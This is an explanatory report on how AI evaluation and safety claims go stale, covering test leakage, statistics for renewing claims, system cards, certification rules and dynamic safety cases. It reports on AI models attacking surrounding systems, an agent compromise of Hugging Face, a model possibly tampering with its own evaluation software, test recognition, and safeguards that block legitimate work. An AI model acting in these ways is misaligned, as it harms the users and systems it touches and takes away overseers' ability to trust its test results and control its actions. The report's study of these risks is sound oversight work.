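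To choose a date, the team can estimate how quickly unnoticed leaks might weaken the test. At the pass rates from the team's first test, a fit candidate passes 90% of the time, while an unfit one passes 10% of the time before a leak and 60% after it. If the team wants a pass to raise an even prior to at least 80%, the likelihood ratio must be at least 4. An unfit candidate's overall chance of passing then can't exceed 22.5%, which allows at most a 25% chance that the tasks have leaked. If the chance of an unnoticed leak is 5% a month, the test reaches this limit after about five and a half months. At 2% a month, it reaches it after about 14 months.

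The monthly rate is a guess, so the result is rough, but it shows why tests need different shelf lives. A team that keeps its tasks and models on its own machines can justify a later date than one that sends the tasks to several outside companies. This calculation sets the last date for testing new candidates. A recorded comparison of two unchanged agents instead needs a date based on how quickly the company's work changes, because the bugs its engineers face next year may differ from those in the test.

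### Narrowing a claim and renewing it

The team wants to claim that agent 6.0 is better than agent 5.2 at the company's software work in general. Of the 400 single-service bugs, agent 6.0 solved 46 that agent 5.2 didn't, and agent 5.2 solved 22 that agent 6.0 didn't, a net gain of 24 bugs, or 6 percentage points. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this favourable to agent 6.0 would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. This is good evidence that agent 6.0 is better at single-service bugs, but it doesn't test other kinds of work.

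The team therefore runs both agents on 200 tasks from a new family, in which an agent must use a service's logs to find out why the service is slow. Agent 6.0 solves 17 tasks that agent 5.2 fails, and fails 13 that agent 5.2 solves. The gain is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 7.

The new result neither confirms nor refutes the general claim, because its interval includes both zero and the 6-point gain from the first family. Even if agent 6.0 were truly 6 points better at diagnosing slow services, a test of this size would have only about a two-in-three chance of showing a clear gain. The team also can't claim that the advantage is smaller on the new family, because the interval for the 4-point difference between the two gains runs from about −3 to 11, which includes zero.

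Combining the results would hide this uncertainty. Across all 600 tasks, agent 6.0 alone solved 63 and agent 5.2 alone solved 35, which would again occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But most of that evidence comes from single-service bugs, which make up two-thirds of the tasks only because the team had more of them. The team should keep the families separate and narrow its claim:

> With harness 2.1, agent 6.0 solves 2 to 10 percentage points more of the single-service bug tasks than agent 5.2. It is at most about 3 points worse at diagnosing slow services, and may be better.

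To widen the claim again, the team would need more tasks from the new family. If the agents continue to differ on 15% of tasks, about 260 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points at the 5% level. If the true gain is only 2 points, the team would need about 2,300 tasks, and may decide that such a small gain isn't worth the effort to detect.

In September, an engineer discovers that a contractor put the 400 single-service tasks and their fixes in a public repository in March. The training data for agent 6.0's model runs to April, while agent 5.2 uses an older model. The leak could have helped only agent 6.0, so the claim that it is better on single-service bugs lapses. The team no longer has good evidence for that claim, but the leak doesn't show that agent 6.0 is worse, so the lapse alone is no reason to bring back agent 5.2. The result on slow services still stands,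 because none of those 200 tasks leaked.

A smaller leak might leave some of the evidence usable. Suppose the contractor had published only 40 of the tasks, including 12 that agent 6.0 alone had solved and two that agent 5.2 alone had solved. Without those 40 tasks, agent 6.0 alone solved 34 and agent 5.2 alone solved 20. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that favourable to agent 6.0 would occur about 4% of the time. The claim would still lapse if the team had set a pass mark of 1% before the test. With a pass mark of 5%, it could stand on the remaining 360 tasks, with a smaller gain of about 4 points.

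After the full leak, rerunning the same 400 tasks can't renew the claim. The team must run both agents on fresh single-service bugs that neither agent's model could have seen. If the agents differ on about 17% of tasks, as they did before, 290 fresh tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points at the 5% level. But memorised fixes may have produced part of the original 6-point gain, and the same chance of detecting a 4-point gain would require about 650 tasks. If agent 6.0 passes, the renewed claim should give the gain on the fresh tasks, with their own date and use count, and omit the old 6 points.

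## Renewing safety claims when evaluations go stale

If the coding team's claim about agent 6.0 lapses, the company may be using an agent that is no better than the old one. The risk is greater when a developer's claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon lapses, because the developer may already have released a dangerous model. A rule-out claim like this can also become false without any change to the model, because someone finds a better way to use it.

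### How a rule-out claim ages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the company's tests of that model. For most of the danger tests, a failure supports the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Likelihood ratios show how such a test loses its value. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Situation | Harmless models that fail | Dangerous models that fail | Chance that a failing model is harmless, from an even prior |
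|---|---|---|---|
| New test, good tools | 70% | 2% | 97% |
| New test, poor tools | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| Old test, good tools | 10% | 2% | 83% |

Failing the old test is still fairly good evidence that a model is safe, but nine out of ten harmless models now pass it. A model that passes has a 48% chance of being harmless, almost the same as before it took the test.

Opus 4.6's results show how much the harness can affect a model's score. In one test, the model had to make machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which it equates with 40 hours of an expert's work. The model stayed below the threshold with the standard harness, but with an experimental one it reached 427-fold, more than twice its standard result.

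More attempts can have the same effect. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 30. A claim that a model can't do a task is therefore based on its failure with certain tools in a certain number of attempts, and the claim should include both.

Anthropic reduces this problem by testing several versions of a model from different points in training, including some without the safety training that makes models refuse. For each automated biology test, it reports the highest score from any version, which is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability. That score still doesn't reflect what the model could do with tools built later.

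Faulty items can also make a model look safe. Anthropic used 45 of the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified to check for an early level of autonomy. The threshold was half the tasks, or 22.5, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. If three of the 45 had tests that reject every correct fix, the model would have solved more than half of the other 42. Anthropic calls the 45 tasks valid, but OpenAI's audit of Verified found unfair tests in many of the problems that models often fail. Crossing the threshold would have changed little, because Anthropic already met the security standard it requires at that level.

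### What replaced the saturated tests

Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomous AI research, most of those for its higher biological threshold, and all of its current cyber tests. METR's time-horizon tasks were nearing their ceiling in the same month. Anthropic replaced the automated results mainly with human judgement and trials.

For autonomy, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tools could bring Opus 4.6 to that level within three months. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not called it unlikely. Each either had judged a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result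 as none out of 16.

Anthropic had reason to question the five, because several had given answers that seemed inconsistent. But it doesn't report questioning the other 11, who could have misunderstood the threshold in the opposite direction. It also set no pass mark for the survey in advance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's judgement of the risk, and not only of the capability, rests mainly on these 16 people's answers.

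The survey provided evidence that is unavailable from short tests. Staff who used the model every day reported that it struggled to manage week-long tasks, revise its plans when it learned something new, and keep track of large codebases. However, these employees were judging their own company's product, and Anthropic expects such judgements to become much more ambiguous.

For biology, Anthropic relied on expert testers and on trials that measured how much the model helped people. In one trial, experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted its critical failures out of a possible 18.

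| Model that assisted | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Groups with more time had fewer failures, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic says the different conditions may explain some of the gap.

Anthropic also changed the threshold for this trial. It had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considers more representative of how hard it is to turn a complex protocol into physical work. Opus 4.6 was above both figures, so the change didn't affect its result. But a later model that averaged three failures would now stay within the rule-out range, although it would have raised concern under the old threshold. The new figure may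 be better, but someone outside the company should approve a change that makes safety easier to claim as models improve.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own test results, though it judged the risk to be small. If a model did this, every result that depends on the software would be in doubt.

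In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the decision to release the model but thinks the process behind it is breaking down. Anthropic said its case that the model had not crossed the autonomy threshold was weaker than for any earlier model. It therefore prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would require if the model had crossed the threshold. In that report, Anthropic argues that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

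### Safety by comparison

By September, Anthropic was relying heavily on comparisons with models it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (a level the company calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). The main argument is that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below CB-2, and shares several of the weaknesses that kept it there.

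The argument about AI research is similar. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1, but far from able to replace its researchers. The company's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August records that the company had changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons since February. The claim therefore isn't quite the same as the one made in February, and the September card isn't a simple renewal of the February one.

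Anthropic had made the same kind of argument twice before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares that model with Mythos Preview, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts the comparison but objects that the autonomy tests remain saturated and that the company is "going on vibes". The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8* also calls the approach reasonable, but calls it unfortunate that Anthropic used it as a reason to skip some manual tests.

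Comparing a new model with a reference model can save a lot of testing if the developer tested the reference well and the new model isn't better at anything relevant to the danger. But small differences can accumulate. Suppose a developer accepts any model that scores no more than 2 points above its reference on a capability scale, and each accepted model becomes the next reference. After five releases, the latest model could be 10 points above the last fully tested one. Comparing every release with that last fully tested model would prevent this. The developer should also record which claims depend on which reference, because if someone later shows that a reference model was dangerous, every claim based on it lapses too.

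Outside testing of Opus 5.5 was limited. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with its own conclusion, but METR says it didn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as authoritative about a developer's declared procedure, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

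### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI made a rule-in claim 25 days after losing a rule-out claim. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal.

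On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. While still testing the model, OpenAI paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring its actions in all agentic uses. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary.

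OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws.

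OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them. In the browser, opening a file was enough for the attack to escape the protected environment and run commands on the computer.

This evidence should age better than a test the model failed. Leaked test answers can't explain how the model found flaws that nobody knew about, and better tools can't change the fact that an attack succeeded. The published results are less conclusive about whether the model can attack "many" systems, as OpenAI's definition requires, because they describe expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement about other systems.

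### The case for precaution and its cost

OpenAI tightened its controls while Critical capability was still a possibility. Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not a model is dangerous, and prevent harm worth H if it is. They are worthwhile when the chance of danger is greater than C ÷ H. If H is 50 times C, a developer should add safeguards whenever that chance exceeds 2%.

This is a demanding standard for a rule-out claim. In the earlier table, a model that failed the new test with good tools still had a 3% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should keep the safeguards. A developer that waits for proof of danger would often leave out safeguards whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

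The drawbacks can be considerable. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also warned users that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that don't appear related to security. OpenAI's post doesn't include an estimate of how much legitimate work the safeguards stop, so an outsider can't calculate whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

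Anthropic accepted similar drawbacks with Opus 5.5 by choosing a temporarily wider safety margin while it tries to reduce false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, and that biologists whose work the safeguards impede can apply for verification. An engineer fixing her own company's software may therefore get help from a weaker model, which could leave flaws unfixed for longer.

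A precautionary label also needs a rule for removing it. If a developer applies the label to every new model and never withdraws it, readers can no longer use it to tell which models are dangerous. The developer should say in advance what evidence would lower the rating, such as a controlled trial large enough to rule out a harmful effect of a stated size.

A developer that relies on safeguards as a precaution is claiming that they will prevent harm, rather than that the model can't cause it, and this claim can also go stale. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to stop the rest, and a new way past them could immediately invalidate the claim.

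In another test, OpenAI gave models the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 50, Astra's true rate could still be nearly 6%.

### A laboratory trial with a date on it

A trial with people can provide better evidence about real danger than an automated test, but its results also become outdated. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material.

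In the group with AI, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence, which is a useful correction to what high scores on written biology tests might suggest.

With so few successes, the trial couldn't exclude a substantial effect. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. The result is therefore consistent with AI doubling the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

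The trial supports only the narrow claim that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase the share of novices who completed this sequence under these conditions. It doesn't establish the same for a model released in 2026, which may give better advice, interpret photographs of an experiment more accurately or identify a novice's mistakes earlier. Novices may also have become better at using AI. A developer could use the trial for a later model only by showing that the model was no more helpful than those tested, but the recent system cards describe newer models as more capable in general.

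The result also does not show that applying precautionary safeguards in 2025 was a mistake, since that decision depended on the evidence available at the time. Anthropic applied such safeguards against biological weapons risks with Claude Opus 4 before the trial's results were available. The result could be a reason to relax safeguards on mid-2025 models, but the interval is wide enough that a cautious developer might still keep them.

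### Rules for renewing a claim

The coding team gave its claim a validity window with an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. Company policies, European rules and older certification schemes differ in how they use dates and events.

| Rule | Renewal by date | Renewal by event | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | A new risk report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model | Anthropic |
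| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None for a model's evaluation | A new frontier model, or a change that makes the old reports inapplicable | OpenAI |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | A new report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A material change, a serious incident, or evidence that undermines the tests | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
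| Article 44 of the EU AI Act | Four or five years at most | The certifying body finds that the system no longer complies | The certifying body |
| FIPS 140, for encryption products | Usually five years | A change to the product, or a serious fault | The US and Canadian governments |

To account for better tools, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines computing power with more efficient methods, or six months of improvements in training and prompting. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure them directly.

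Under version 3.0, Anthropic reviews its models together in periodic risk reports. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how the model changes the analysis. Anthropic decides what counts as significantly more capable. It has since changed the rules on which dates each report covers.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model's evaluation is reopened only by events, such as a release, a new feature or an unexpectedly large gain from a minor update. OpenAI decides whether the old reports are still "reasonably applicable". The framework sets no deadline for retesting a model that OpenAI hasn't changed, even if outsiders build a better harness for it.

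The EU code has the most complete list of events that require an update. A developer that signs the code must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools, more computing power during use, serious incidents with similar models, and developments that undermine earlier tests. If the developer plans to change the model itself, it must update the report before releasing the change.

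One exception to the code's six-month rule applies when the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report. A developer might claim this exception for a model it hasn't modified, even if users have found better ways to use it. The list of events should cover that case, but only if the developer notices and acknowledges it.

Article 44 sets fixed time limits but covers different systems. A certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, and up to four years for other high-risk uses. The certifying body can extend the certificate after a new assessment, or suspend or withdraw it early. A substantial modification also requires a new assessment under Article 43. Many high-risk systems have no certificate to expire because the Act lets providers assess their own systems.

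Four years is very long compared with the life of a benchmark. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that the Act relies on benchmarks both for high-risk systems and for identifying general-purpose models with systemic risk. They also criticise evaluators for testing a system once and paying too little attention to how people use it later. Akhtar and colleagues warn that regulators often can't update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go stale. A regulator could avoid this by specifying what a test must be able to show, and requiring a recent check that it still distinguishes between systems, instead of naming the test.

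### What encryption certificates teach

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for encryption products, and federal agencies must use products that have passed its tests. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that certifies these products. A certificate normally lasts five years, after which the product moves from the active list to a historical one. An agency may keep using a historical product if it accepts the risk, but shouldn't buy it for new systems. If the programme revokes a certificate, agencies may no longer use the product.

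AI developers could adopt the distinction between the historical list, which is for claims that have lapsed, and revocation, which is for claims that someone has disproved. When a rule-out claim passes its expiry date, a company might keep the model in its existing uses under closer monitoring, but not give it new tools or wider access. If someone demonstrates the dangerous ability, the company should restrict the model at once.

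The scheme also shows how a strict rule can work against safety. A certificate applies to an exact version of a product, so a patch that fixes a security flaw can leave the user with an uncertified version. The programme has created a faster route for such fixes, but an agency may still have to choose temporarily between the flawed certified version and the patched uncertified one. AI developers may update their safeguards every week, so they should separate the claim about what a model can do from the claim about its safeguards. Otherwise, improving a filter would end both claims.

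A whole standard can expire too. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to the historical list in September 2026, even those less than five years old. A new method for drawing out a model's abilities could similarly weaken many rule-out claims at once, because the tests that models failed earlier didn't use it.

### Safety cases that change during deployment

A safety case can make renewal easier because it shows which conclusions depend on which evidence. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report has eight main claims. The first, a rule-out claim, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. If a new test revealed strong covert capabilities, the first claim would fail, and Anthropic would have to decide whether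 the others were enough to support its conclusion. The report lists some ways the first claim could fail, including abilities that appear suddenly as models grow and models that recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes connecting such an argument to measurements the developer collects while people use the system. When a measurement crosses its limit, software identifies the claims that depend on it, and someone must review them. For a model like Astra, the connections might look like this.

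| Claim | What the developer watches | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a certain attack | Its score on harmless tasks of the same type with the best public harness | A rise of 10 points triggers a new danger test within two weeks |
| The safeguards block misuse | Successful attempts to get round them | One serious success restricts access the same day |
| The model stays within its instructions | Unauthorised actions that monitors detect | One serious case pauses the affected use |

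The first row covers the usual way rule-out claims go stale. Running the full danger test every week would be expensive, but the developer can cheaply check whether new tools have made the model better at related tasks. The limits need the same scrutiny as other thresholds, because a developer that sets them too high will never have to act.

Incidents have already changed such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the company had disclosed incidents involving its models. OpenAI based its test of whether models attack surrounding systems on the incident in which its agents compromised Hugging Face. In both cases, incidents exposed a problem before a scheduled review did, so developers need a way to reopen a safety case at any time.

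Reopening the case helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs its own model can restrict access, add monitoring or withdraw the model. But if the company has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with a copy can keep using the model with whatever tools appear later. A rule-out claim for such a release therefore needs a much larger margin from the start.
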